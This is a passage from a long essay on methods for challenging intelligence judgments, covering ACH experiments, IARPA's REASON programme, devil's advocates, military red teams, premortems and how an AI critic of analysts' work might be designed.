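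ACH would be right if the fifth item nearly ruled out A. If that item had only a 1% chance of turning up under A, for example, B would be four times as likely as A. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the scoring rule comes from misapplying the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that science advances by refuting hypotheses. One black swan refutes "all swans are white," but few single pieces of evidence could refute "Iran is developing a nuclear weapon," and most intelligence questions involve claims like the one about Iran.

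Bayes's rule also includes P(A)/P(B), how likely hypothesis A was relative to hypothesis B before the evidence came in, and ACH has no step for this. ACH doesn't clearly define "consistent" either. An analyst could take it to mean that the evidence is likely if the hypothesis is true, or that the hypothesis is likely given the evidence, and these two probabilities can be very different.

Small differences in how people use the scale can also reverse the result. Mandel and colleagues imagine three analysts who agree that five items count mildly against A and three count more heavily against B. All three give A a score of −5. The one who is quick to use −2 gives B a score of −6, so A ranks first. The second gives B −5, which is a tie, and the third, who is slow to use −2, gives B −3, so B ranks first. (The paper's own text swaps the first and last results.)

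Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) makes analysts write down inconvenient evidence but lets them decide how much it counts. The wall across the supposed path of Curveball's trailers would have had its own row in the ACH matrix, but the analysts who explained the wall away could have rated it as neutral, and it would then have added nothing to the score.

### An experiment with 50 British analysts

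Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 UK intelligence analysts, whose average age was 28 and average experience was 14 months. They randomly assigned 25 analysts to take their scheduled ACH training before working on a problem, and to use ACH on it. The other 25 took the training afterwards and could approach the problem however they liked.

In the problem, an imaginary region has four tribes: the hostile Acanda (5% of the population) and Conda (30%), and the friendly Bango (20%) and Dengo (45%). The analyst's government has captured an inhabitant at random and given him a truth serum, so it knows twelve facts about him, such as his age group, his languages and whether he has a job. The analysts also received the percentage of each tribe with each trait. They had to estimate the chances that he belonged to each tribe, that he was friendly and that he was hostile. They also had to rate how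 useful each fact was.

Assuming the traits are independent within each tribe, Bayes's rule makes him most likely a Conda (46%), followed by Dengo (31%), Bango (15%) and Acanda (8%). Before any evidence, a Dengo is 1.5 times as likely as a Conda. Of the twelve facts, four fit both tribes equally well, and the effects of six others cancel out exactly. The remaining two are that he wears traditional clothing and that his skin isn't fair, each of which is true of 60% of Conda and 40% of Dengo. Each multiplies the odds in favour of Conda by 1.5, so together they reverse the initial odds and make a Conda 1.5 times as likely as a Dengo. A five-point scale can easily be too coarse to record differences of that size.

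| | ACH group | Control group | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the four tribe probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Sum of the four tribe probabilities | 177% | 154% | 100% |
| Correlation with the correct ranking of tribes | 0.29 | 0.24 | 1 |
| Correlation between rated and real usefulness of facts | 0.68 | 0.17 | 1 |

The average gap between an analyst's probability and the correct one was larger in the ACH group than in the control group. An analyst picked at random from the ACH group had a 62% chance of being less accurate than one picked at random from the control group. With only 25 people in each group, chance could explain the difference. The results are compatible with ACH doing anything from reducing the average error by 0.02 to increasing it by 0.11. They rule out a big improvement on this task but don't settle whether ACH does harm.

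Both groups showed a large unpacking effect. When analysts judged only "friendly" and "hostile," their two answers added up to nearly 100%. When they judged the same possibilities as four tribes, the total was 82 percentage points higher in the ACH group and 56 points higher in the control group. The difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance. The analysts answered all these questions on one page, with the four tribes one after another. Mandel and colleagues expect the inconsistency to be worse in real reports, where related estimates may be pages apart.

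ACH's one clear success was that analysts who used it were much better at telling which facts were informative, but this didn't help them reach a better answer. In the control group, people who rated the facts well also tended to give more accurate probabilities, but in the ACH group the two were almost unrelated. Mandel and colleagues tentatively suggest that analysts learn about the evidence by rating it row by row, but the scoring rule then discards much of what they learned.

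Neither group did well. Answering with random numbers would have given an average error of 0.33. Ignoring every fact about the prisoner and giving each tribe 25% would have given an error of about 0.13, and copying the tribes' shares of the population would have given about 0.10. The last two methods would both have beaten the average analyst in either group, although copying the shares would have rated the wrong tribe most likely.

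The problem supplied every hypothesis and all the evidence, so it mostly tested how people weigh considerations and hardly tested whether they find them. Defenders of ACH can fairly object that helping people find them is a large part of the method's purpose. The problem also included exact percentages and a truth serum, which real intelligence problems lack. Mandel and colleagues accept that the task was artificial, but see no reason why a method that fails on an easy version of the problem should succeed on a less clear one. That seems right about the scoring, but it doesn't answer the objection about hypotheses that nobody would otherwise have thought of.

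### What the analysts wrote down

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, examined the written workings of the same 50 analysts. In the ACH group, 23 of the 25 took account of all twelve facts, compared with 17 in the control group. Fifteen of the ACH users also tested how sensitive their conclusions were, compared with one person in the control group.

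However, only three people in the ACH group used the tribes' shares of the population, compared with 13 in the control group. This was a serious omission, because someone could have done well using those shares alone. A plausible explanation is that the matrix has rows for evidence but nowhere to put a starting probability. People who follow a checklist closely may stop looking for things that aren't on it, much as people who saw the pruned fault tree didn't notice that branches were missing.

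Most of the ACH group also ignored the method's most distinctive rule, which is to count only the evidence against each hypothesis. Five people followed it, while 19 also counted the evidence in favour. In the control group, 14 people drew a matrix with hypotheses in columns and evidence in rows, unprompted. The experiment therefore compared a trained group that only partly followed ACH with a control group that partly used it without training. This makes it a poor test of the scoring rule itself, but a fair test of what an agency gains from the time it spends on training.

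Nine of the 25 people in the ACH group picked the Conda as the most likely tribe, as did eight of the 24 people in the control group whose choice Dhami and colleagues could determine. Random guessing would have led about six people in each group to pick the Conda.

### Correcting the answers afterwards

Mandel and colleagues got much better results by correcting the analysts' numbers afterward. Suppose an analyst gives the four tribes probabilities of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which add up to 120%. The closest set that adds up to 100% is 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. Correcting every analyst's answers this way reduced the average error from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 0.09, 61% below the original error. Most of the gain from averaging came from the first two or three analysts, so an agency wouldn't need a large group.

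The 61% improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because the original answers added up to so much more than 100% that almost anything that lowered them would have helped. Averaging random numbers reduced their error by a comparable amount, and giving each of the four tribes 25% would have achieved about two-thirds of the improvement. The analysts' average did contain real information, because it ranked the tribes more accurately as more people joined the group, while averaging more random numbers didn't improve the ranking. But its error was about the same as the error from using the tribes' population shares as the answers.

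Real forecasts provide some evidence too. Mandel and Alan Barnes found in 2014 that analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident, and that moving their probabilities closer to 0% or 100% removed much of this bias. In 2018 Stastny and Lehner reported that a classified prediction market, which pools many analysts' forecasts, was substantially more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports on the same questions. The reports didn't always state probabilities, so readers had to infer them. When those readers made their own forecasts after reading the reports, they were marginally more accurate than the market, which casts doubt on how much the market added.

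An AI advisor could offer some of this help without recommending anything. It could point out that an analyst's four probabilities add up to 154%, or that the analyst hasn't used the size of each tribe, and both points are easy for anyone to check. In this experiment, either one would probably have helped more than a longer list of hypotheses or a tidier matrix.

### Other experiments

The older experiments on ACH are too small to settle much. In a 2008 experiment with 24 people, Paul Lehner and three co-authors found that ACH reduced confirmation bias (the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes) among people without experience as analysts. It did not reduce the bias among those with experience, partly because they had shown less of it to begin with. Another 2008 experiment had nine groups of three students but no comparison group, because all of them used a version of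 ACH.

Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, made the test more realistic by giving 227 people evidence that varied in the reliability of its source and how credible the information seemed. In a legal version, 191 law students investigated a suspect who looked guilty. Students trained in analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and students who had only read about cognitive bias both mostly chose questions that could clear the suspect, and the two groups' estimates of guilt didn't differ. Only about a third of the students trained in ACH used the matrix. Reviewers who compared six experiments on ACH concluded that the method as a whole does little or nothing to improve judgment and may harm it, although some parts of it might help.

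The standard layout of the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) matrix may not help. In an experiment with 161 staff and students at a UK university, researchers presented the same evidence in an ACH matrix, in a matrix with one row per hypothesis instead of one column, or as text. They designed the problem so that people who looked only at supporting evidence would choose one hypothesis, and people who also considered contrary evidence would choose the other. Most people given the ACH matrix or the text chose the hypothesis with more support, while most of those given one row per hypothesis chose the other. The researchers suggest that reading across a row lets people weigh one hypothesis at a time, whereas the standard layout makes them keep several in mind at once. This is one result on one task, but the change would be easy for a software designer to try.

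The same researchers gave 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets similar problems in the standard ACH layout. Two-thirds balanced the evidence for and against each hypothesis, 19% relied on supporting evidence alone, and 15% relied on contrary evidence alone, as ACH prescribes. Another pair of problems tested whether they would change their choice when the credibility of the evidence changed. Nearly everyone who balanced the evidence changed their choice, but only a third of those who relied on contrary evidence alone did. That group had only nine people, so the figure is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that ACH corrects for a bias that most trained analysts don't show on problems like these, and that relying only on contrary evidence is itself biased.

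Flexible aids may work better than techniques with fixed steps. IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, funded an online experiment that compared people reasoning unaided, people following a technique with a fixed order of steps, and people using a flexible tool called TRACE. The TRACE group produced the highest-quality reasoning. However, the participants were American graduates recruited online, not analysts, and better reasoning does not necessarily lead to a more accurate answer. An AI advisor that comments on whatever the analyst is doing would be more like TRACE than ACH.

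### Broader reports and accurate ones

The techniques have more support outside these experiments. Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, compared ACH with less formal approaches in 2000 and found that it had significant advantages, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006). Stephen Coulthart reviewed twelve techniques in 2017 and judged that ACH was "found to be effective and had a highly credible evidence base." Mandel and colleagues think this verdict is unwarranted because most of the studies behind it were small, many lacked a proper control group and almost none measured accuracy.

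The most useful evidence in favour of the techniques comes from actual intelligence reports. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017), a pilot study for the research organisation RAND, reviewed a limited sample of them. The minority of reports that used structured techniques covered a broader range of possible outcomes and implications than the rest, though in some of them the key assumptions and the logic of the technique were unclear. The study draws no firm conclusions. Because the techniques were not assigned at random, the broader coverage may arise because analysts use them on questions that already have many possible answers.

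If the RAND finding holds up, it doesn't contradict the experiments. Suppose two analysts each write a report on whether a foreign government will fall within a year, and governments in its position fall 15% of the time. The first writes only that the government has an 85% chance of surviving. The second discusses a coup, a lost election and a forced resignation, gives each a 15% chance, and adds these up to a 45% chance of a fall. The second report is broader but much less accurate, and its breadth may have caused the error through the unpacking effect.

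The second report could still be more useful. A minister who had never thought of a coup can now prepare an evacuation plan, which costs little and would matter a great deal if one happened. In Quiggin's model, awareness of a danger is most valuable in this situation. But a minister deciding whether to lend the government money needs a roughly accurate estimate of the chance that it will fall, and the second report would mislead them. Agencies that want to know whether a technique or an AI advisor works have to measure breadth and accuracy separately. RAND looked at breadth, and Mandel and colleagues measured accuracy on a problem where every outcome was already listed.

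Heuer objected to judging his method by accuracy. In a 2009 lecture, he said that an estimate depends on what people know at the time, and that it is hard to tell from a single event whether a probability was accurate. He preferred to judge the quality of the analysis. His objection has some force when intelligence reports are marked right or wrong in hindsight, but little in the tribe experiment, where the correct probabilities followed from the information the analysts had. Judging quality also raises the question of how far raters agree about it.

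### REASON

The most direct attempt to build an advisor for analysts is IARPA's REASON programme, short for Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online. Its manager, Steven Rieber, had helped train analysts in structured techniques, but they told him they often didn't have time to use them. In DefenseScoop's *IARPA to develop novel AI that automatically generates tips*, Rieber describes software that would comment on an analyst's draft at the press of a button. According to the programme page, IARPA's *REASON*, it would work like a grammar checker for evidence and reasoning, and would not add to the analyst's workload.

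In Rieber's example, an analyst presses the button and the software finds a report with evidence against their claim, which they hadn't realised was relevant. The analyst then lowers their confidence in the judgment. The software could also point out supporting evidence or a flaw in the logic. These are all considerations, but IARPA also wants the software to help analysts decide which explanation has the strongest support, and that kind of help is closer to a recommendation.

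Finding the missed report would meet the first of the five conditions for useful advice. Lowering the analyst's confidence could make the judgment more or less accurate, depending on how confident it was before. If analysts' forecasts are often underconfident, as Mandel and Barnes found, a tool that turned up mostly contrary evidence could push some good judgments even further towards 50%. Rieber expects analysts to use the valuable suggestions and discard the rest. The tribe experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because its ACH users could tell which evidence was useful and still gave probabilities that were no better.

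The programme opened for bids in March 2023 (Cooper, 2023, *IARPA, Army Issue BAA on Intelligence Analysis Report Program*). IARPA planned to fund several teams with different approaches and have an independent team test their systems, in two phases of 24 and 18 months. IARPA's earlier fact sheet, *REASON* (2022), lists both the builders and the testers as "TBD." The programme page lists dozens of companies and universities that expressed interest but doesn't identify the winners, and no test results appear to be public as of December 2026. The lack of published results isn't evidence that the programme failed, because the two phases would have lasted until November 2026 even if work had begun on the day bids closed in May 2023, and an intelligence agency might well keep the results to itself.

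Rieber said in early 2023 that this kind of technology did not exist. Commercial language models can now write such comments on almost any draft, but there is still no public test of whether the comments make analysts more accurate.

*GroundWork* (2026) shows how an advisor might combine language models with something like an ACH matrix. The analyst writes two competing judgments, and the software searches a set of documents for evidence, assesses which way each item points on each judgment, and presents the results in a table with one row per item. Its developers tried it on five public assessments of the supply of rare-earth magnets, with judgments about the next five years. Neither judgment had good support, and much of the evidence, such as limited domestic production of magnets, described problems that both sides took for granted. Such evidence can make an analyst feel well informed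 without helping them choose between the judgments.

That is useful to know before publishing a confident forecast. ACH users also did best at this part of the work in the tribe experiment, so the software may be automating the half of ACH that works. The developers evaluated it through worked scenarios and expert feedback, which can show that people find a tool sensible, as experts also found Heuer's matrix, but not that it makes them more accurate.

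### How agencies use AI in analysis now

The AI tools that intelligence agencies have described in public mostly summarise and draft text. The CIA's OSIRIS platform uses language models to summarise large amounts of open-source (non-secret) material and lets analysts ask a chatbot questions about it, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*. The agency has also begun to produce reports with AI assistance and talks about AI "coworkers" and teams of AI agents, according to Developments Today's *The CIA is describing a future of hybrid human-AI intelligence work*.

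This reverses the arrangement that REASON set out to build, in which the analyst would write and the machine would look for what was missing. When a machine drafts or summarises, the analyst has to notice what it left out, and the experiment with pruned fault trees suggests that even experts are bad at this. A summary is also a selection, and Stasser and Titus's experiment with students shows how far a selection of true facts can sway people. An agency could have a second AI check the draft for omissions. The public accounts don't make clear how much of the CIA's use is of this sort.

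"We have to move fast. We have to be aggressive," CIA director John Ratcliffe said of new technology in the summer of 2026, in remarks quoted by DiMolfetta (2026) in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*. Contributors to the agency's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, have been more cautious. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), in its June issue, warns that analysts may give AI assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative, and that the models produce many hypotheses that are convincing but wrong. From an advisor meant to suggest hypotheses, these would be the most time-consuming kind of false warning, because analysts would have to investigate each one to find out that it was worthless.

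Two September 2026 articles in the journal consider the problem from the analyst's side. In *AI and Expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as a kind of delegation, in which decision-makers hand over the work of observing the world and making sense of it. An analyst who passes some of that work to an AI delegates it a second time, and the decision-maker may not know which parts. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst in US naval intelligence, is more worried about speed. He argues that digital platforms that reward fast, easily read work can gradually make it harder for analysts to understand a subject deeply or hold back from a judgment, and that this rarely causes an immediate error. Rieber wanted software to save analysts time because they had too little of it to question their own drafts, but Edmondson's argument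 implies that an agency could use the saved time to produce more reports.

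## Devil's advocates, red teams and premortems

With ACH and REASON, analysts question their own work with the help of a matrix or software. Organisations have also given this task to other people, either by appointing someone to disagree or by setting aside an hour when everyone has to disagree.

A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against the favoured view, whether or not they believe the argument. The Berkeley psychologist Charlan Nemeth gives the history in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In 1587 the Catholic Church began appointing someone to argue against each proposed saint, and it dropped the traditional post in 1983. When the Church later considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud and believed it. The Church heard his argument and decided it was irrelevant.

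A red team is a group assigned to challenge a plan or judgment, often by thinking as an opponent would. In a premortem, planners imagine that their plan has failed and explain why.

Suppose a general staff wants to land troops on a beach. A devil's advocate would argue in the planning meeting that the landing is a mistake. This is meant to counter conformity, since officers with doubts may stay quiet when everyone else seems to agree. A red team would play the defenders and work out how to sink the boats, because planners often fail to imagine what a capable enemy would do. In a premortem, which is meant to counter overconfidence in the plan, the commander would ask each officer to imagine that it is next month and the landing was a disaster, then write down what went wrong.

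### Experiments with organised conflict

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) ran the best-known comparison. Groups of business students worked on a company's strategy and had to produce recommendations and state the assumptions behind them. In the devil's advocacy groups, half the members wrote a plan and the other half criticised it, and the first half revised it until both could accept it. Other groups used dialectical inquiry, in which the second half builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions and the two sides debate. The consensus groups discussed the case until they agreed.

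Raters judged that the dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy groups produced better recommendations and assumptions than the consensus groups. Dialectical inquiry also produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were keener to work together again. These differences may matter to an organisation that needs the same people to carry out its decisions.

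*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) compared the same methods over time among fast-rising middle managers, and the conflict methods again outperformed consensus. The gain seems to come partly from using what the members already know. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) found that groups using either conflict method produced better recommendations and assumptions than their average member had.

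The advantage of dialectical inquiry over devil's advocacy has not held up so well. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* and found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry. Charles Schwenk pooled the earlier experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis (a statistical combination of many studies). He concluded that devil's advocacy did better than the "expert" approach, in which decision-makers receive a recommendation that nobody challenges. The case for dialectical inquiry was weaker. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision making*, Valacich and Schwenk later summarized the research as showing that both methods beat the expert approach.

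There is decent evidence that organised criticism improves plans on paper. In the strategy experiments, the "better" plans were the ones that raters thought more highly of. The cases had no known correct answer, and nobody carried out the plans to see which made money.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

Nemeth had doubted devil's advocates for years when she and three graduate students began testing them in 1998. They published two experiments in 2001.

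In the first, each participant sat at a table with three other people, separated by partitions, and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing among eight bands that ran from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". Everyone started below $150,000. The messages from the other three were scripted. In one version, all three favoured a low award. In the other two versions, one of them, person B, argued for a high award. Participants in one of these versions believed that this was B's real opinion, and participants in the other believed that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were word for word the same in both.

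Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides about equally. Those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting their original position, which psychologists call bolstering. Nemeth suggests that people who hear out an appointed critic convince themselves they were right.

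The comparison she describes is between devil's advocates and sincere dissenters, so it shows that an assigned critic does less good than a sincere one. It doesn't show whether an assigned critic is worse than no critic, and the strategy experiments suggest that it isn't.

The second experiment tested whether a better-matched devil's advocate could close the gap. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and a confederate typed the same dissenting script every time. She played either a sincere dissenter or one of several versions of a devil's advocate. In one version the group didn't know her real opinion, in another they knew she agreed with them, and in another they knew she believed what she was arguing. Afterwards participants wrote down as many solutions to the problem as they could.

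Only sincere dissent led to more solutions and more creative ones. The versions of the devil's advocate did not differ from one another on any measure. Even a woman known to believe her argument did not have this effect when the experimenter had asked her to make it.

Part of the explanation may be that people treat dissent as evidence. If a colleague who has read the same file sincerely disagrees, the file probably contains some reason to disagree. A devil's advocate would have objected whatever the file contained, like the advisor in the launch example that warns about every plan, so it would be rational to discount the objection. But this can't be the full explanation, because the advocate who was known to believe her case gave the group the same evidence as the sincere dissenter.

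Nemeth argues that people have less reason to work out an answer to someone who is playing devil's advocate, because the role doesn't allow that person to be persuaded. A sincere dissenter also shows courage by persisting at the risk of being disliked, which makes others consider that they might be wrong. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she adds that a majority gets its power from being unanimous, so one person who disagrees frees others to speak, even if that person is mistaken.

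These experiments measured thoughts and ideas, not the accuracy of decisions. The award had no correct size, and a long list of solutions to a management problem may not contain a good one. Research on how groups search for evidence comes a little closer to measuring accuracy.

In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey studied 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies, in groups of three. In some groups, all three members had chosen the same option beforehand, while in others one member had chosen differently from the other two. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. The study measured how strongly each group favoured information that supported its preferred option when looking for more information. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. Confidence helped explain the effect, as groups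 with real disagreement were less confident, and less confident groups searched more evenly.

Disagreement can also help groups reach the right answer, although the early evidence was discouraging. Stasser and Titus had hoped that groups with information divided among their members would do better if the members arrived with different favourites. But only 12% of those groups chose the best candidate, compared with 24% of the groups whose members mostly agreed at the start. Both rates were low, and with 38 groups in all, the difference amounts to only a few groups.

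Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, had 135 groups of three choose among four job candidates. Groups whose members all initially preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever chose the best one. Groups that disagreed beforehand chose the best one significantly more often, even when no member had initially preferred that candidate, and they did better still when one member had. This fits Nemeth's claim that a dissenter can be useful even when wrong, in a task that had a correct answer.

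An appointed devil's advocate may still be useful. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) had three-person groups divide money between two alternatives over several decisions. Escalation, the tendency to keep putting money into a losing course of action, fell in groups that had real disagreement and also gave one member the role of devil's advocate. The role may have kept an existing disagreement in the open. Less escalation is not always an improvement, because some losing projects recover.

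The strategy experiments favoured devil's advocates and Nemeth's did not, which may be because the groups had to respond to criticism differently. In Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan's procedure, the planners had to revise the plan until it satisfied the critics, whereas Nemeth's participants could read the objection and carry on. If this explains the difference, an organisation that has to use an assigned critic can make the criticism more useful by requiring a written answer to each objection.

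### What a premortem changes

A premortem asks everyone to criticise the plan at once, so nobody has to be the lone dissenter. The psychologist Gary Klein described the procedure in 2007. The leader briefs the team and announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Each person privately writes down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally be too polite to mention. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time, starting with the project manager. Afterwards, the manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

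Most of Klein's own examples involve points that somebody in the room already knew. On one military project, a team member who had said nothing until then pointed out that the software would not run well on laptops in the field. The developers turned out to have a shortcut they had been reluctant to mention.

In *The premortem*, Collins calls the academic literature on the method thin and shows that its most famous number is weaker evidence than people think. Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%. The figure comes from Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), where people who imagined that an event had certainly occurred gave about 30% more reasons than people who considered that it might have. The experiment did not assess the quality of the reasons. At that rate, a team that would have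 listed ten reasons would list thirteen, and the extra three could all be false warnings.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) gave 178 university students a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak and assigned them to five conditions, including a premortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons alone. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as either list did. When students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found that a premortem lowered confidence similarly among 53 students reviewing a cybersecurity plan, compared with imagining success or doing an unrelated task.

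As with REASON, lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with. Planners are often too confident, but neither experiment checked whether the plan would have worked.

Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) ran a test that is more informative because it measured whether people find the risks that matter. Collins describes it in detail. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either premortems or brainstorming. The teams had 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a proximity fuse to a torpedo. A panel of senior academics, who did not know which method each team used, scored the results. Premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed more effective changes to the plan. They were also better at naming the rare, serious risks that people had missed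 in the real project that the scenario was based on.

There is also some evidence that premortems improve performance. Fifty-two army cadets, working in teams, did six timed field exercises, half of them with a premortem and half with a standard military review of the plan. Teams that used the premortem committed fewer fouls, fixated less on one approach and took no longer.

Premortems did less well in the largest set of experiments. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three studies and a pilot in which 2,345 people in all predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems generally reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people blamed their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck, and were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. Blaming luck is fairly reasonable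 when predicting a basketball game, but less so for a health goal. These people also worked alone on their own goals, with no colleague who could reveal a shortcut and no manager who had to revise the plan.

### Red teams

The evidence on red teams consists mostly of case accounts, often by people who took part. In a piece for the Atlantic Council, Miller describes an outside red team he led, which reviewed concepts and strategies for the Pentagon from 2002 to 2007. The team held premortems in a couple of dozen reviews and, he says, always learned something new. That is encouraging, but learning something new is an easy standard to meet, and he does not compare the results with those of an ordinary review.

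Paul Van Riper, the retired Marine general who taught Miller the technique, played the enemy commander in Millennium Challenge, a huge American war game in the summer of 2002. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the Americans could not intercept them, then attacked with missiles and small boats and sank 16 warships. Thousands of troops were waiting to rehearse other parts of the exercise, so the controllers refloated the fleet and restricted what he could do next. He gave up his role in protest. The red team had found a serious weakness within days, but the organisation's first response was to restart the game.

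On the evening of 12 September 2001, the CIA's director, George Tenet, decided to form a group of contrarians, the Red Cell. According to Isegoria, he told the group to "tell me things others don't" and make senior officials uncomfortable. Clement, in an article published by the CIA, says the small group consisted mainly of the agency's own analysts. It began with terrorist threats, later covered most regions and subjects, and still exists. One of its first chiefs, Robert Ovelmen, had joined the CIA in 1980 and had worked on the president's daily intelligence briefing, according to The Cipher Brief's *Navigating a More Uncertain World* (2026).

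In a 2010 paper that was later leaked, the Red Cell asked what would follow if other countries came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. An ordinary office would be unlikely to raise this question, because no office is responsible for it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether such papers have improved decisions. The Red Cell had existed for over a year when Powell presented Curveball's story to the United Nations, but it focused on terrorism at first, so its failure to prevent that mistake is only weak evidence against it.

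A red team can also push a correct judgment the wrong way. In 2011, CIA officers put the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad as high as 95%. Shortly before the raid, a red team reviewed the evidence afresh and gave estimates as low as 40%, according to the journalist Peter Bergen's book *Manhunt*. Bin Laden was there, though the lower figure may have been a fair reading of circumstantial evidence. It was also useful because President Obama could see that even a sceptic thought the chance was substantial, and he ordered the raid.

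### Israel's devil's advocate unit

Israeli military intelligence insisted almost until the October 1973 war began that Egypt would not attack. After the war, Israel set up a permanent unit whose job is to dissent. Its nickname, Ipcha Mistabra, is Aramaic for, roughly, "the opposite is more likely". According to a 2007 Brookings Institution paper by Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of research in Israeli military intelligence, the unit consists of experienced officers whom other analysts respect. They write papers that argue against the prevailing assessment and examine drastic changes for the worse that nobody expects. Their memos go straight to the director of military intelligence and the main decision-makers.

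In theory, this answers most of the complaints about devil's advocates, but it did not prevent Israel from being surprised on 7 October 2023, when a Hamas-led attack from Gaza killed about 1,200 people.

According to Israeli press reports, the head of the unit warned in the weeks before the attack that Hamas might soon start a confrontation. The reports describe classified papers, so it is hard to judge how specific the warnings were. A warning that fighting may be near is very different from one that thousands of men will cross the fence in one morning.

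The record of other warnings is clearer. The *New York Times* reported in November 2023 that Israeli officials had obtained a Hamas plan of about 40 pages, code-named Jericho Wall, more than a year before the attack. The plan described much of what later happened. In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel in the division responsible for Gaza praised her work but dismissed the scenario as imaginary. Many officers thought Hamas was deterred and could not carry out anything so ambitious.

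So people had found the point, and the failure was mostly in how it was handled afterwards. The colonel resembles the analysts who had an answer to every doubt about Curveball. The newspaper could not establish whether the prime minister or other top politicians had seen the plan, so they may not have known about it, just as Powell did not know about the doubts.

The warnings of September 2023 look easier to heed in hindsight than they were at the time. A unit whose job is to argue against the prevailing view will usually be wrong, because the prevailing view is usually right. Its readers come to expect contrary papers, so they learn little from another one. We can't judge whether they were foolish to discount the warnings without knowing how many similar ones had come to nothing, and that count is not public.

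### What reviewers conclude

A 2023 review of three structured techniques found support for devil's advocacy and brainstorming but not for analysis of competing hypotheses. An earlier review, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, had found moderate to strong support for all three. It also concluded that conflict tends to improve analysis and that face-to-face collaboration makes people less creative. People usually produce more distinct ideas if they work separately and then pool the results, which is a good reason to have participants in a premortem write privately.

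These conclusions are compatible with Nemeth's, because using a devil's advocate can be better than leaving a plan unchallenged and still be a poor substitute for someone who disagrees. The supporting evidence also comes largely from laboratories and business cases, where the critics were not risking their careers and the group had to listen.

### What an AI version would need

An AI advisor already has some protection from reprisal. It doesn't need promotion, and colleagues can't shun it for being tiresome, so it could say what Klein's quiet team member was afraid to say. But officials who dislike its objections can change its instructions or stop using it, and a supplier that wants to keep the contract may make it more agreeable. The protection would therefore have to cover the advisor's settings, for instance by giving control of them to someone other than the people whose plans it criticises.

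It is harder to make an AI critic independent. A language model that criticises its own assessment may well miss the same things it missed when drafting it. The Red Cell's members came from the same agency as the analysts they challenged, but they had not written the original papers. An AI critic could at least examine the evidence before it sees the draft.

The advisor needs access both to the evidence, such as the doubtful email or the captured plan, and to someone who can act on its objections. The Israeli unit could write to the top of the government. A comment that appears only on the analyst's own screen, as in REASON, reaches the person most likely to have a rebuttal ready.

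Credibility may be the greatest difficulty. An AI told to find objections is an assigned dissenter, and everyone knows it. Nemeth's experiments also presented dissent as text on a screen, and the same words lost their effect when readers learned that someone had requested them. A designer could instead have the AI form its own judgment first and object only when it disagrees. Its silence would then suggest that it agreed, and users could keep a record of how often its objections proved right. This would bring it closer to making a recommendation, since users could infer its verdict when it objected. Experiments with AI would need to test whether people respond to it as they do to a sincere colleague.

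## AI critics tested in groups and clinics

In an early experiment, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave small groups an AI devil's advocate while the groups were already taking advice from another AI (*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*). They built the critic on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model far weaker than current ones, so the experiment is better evidence of how people treat an AI critic than of how good its objections could be today.

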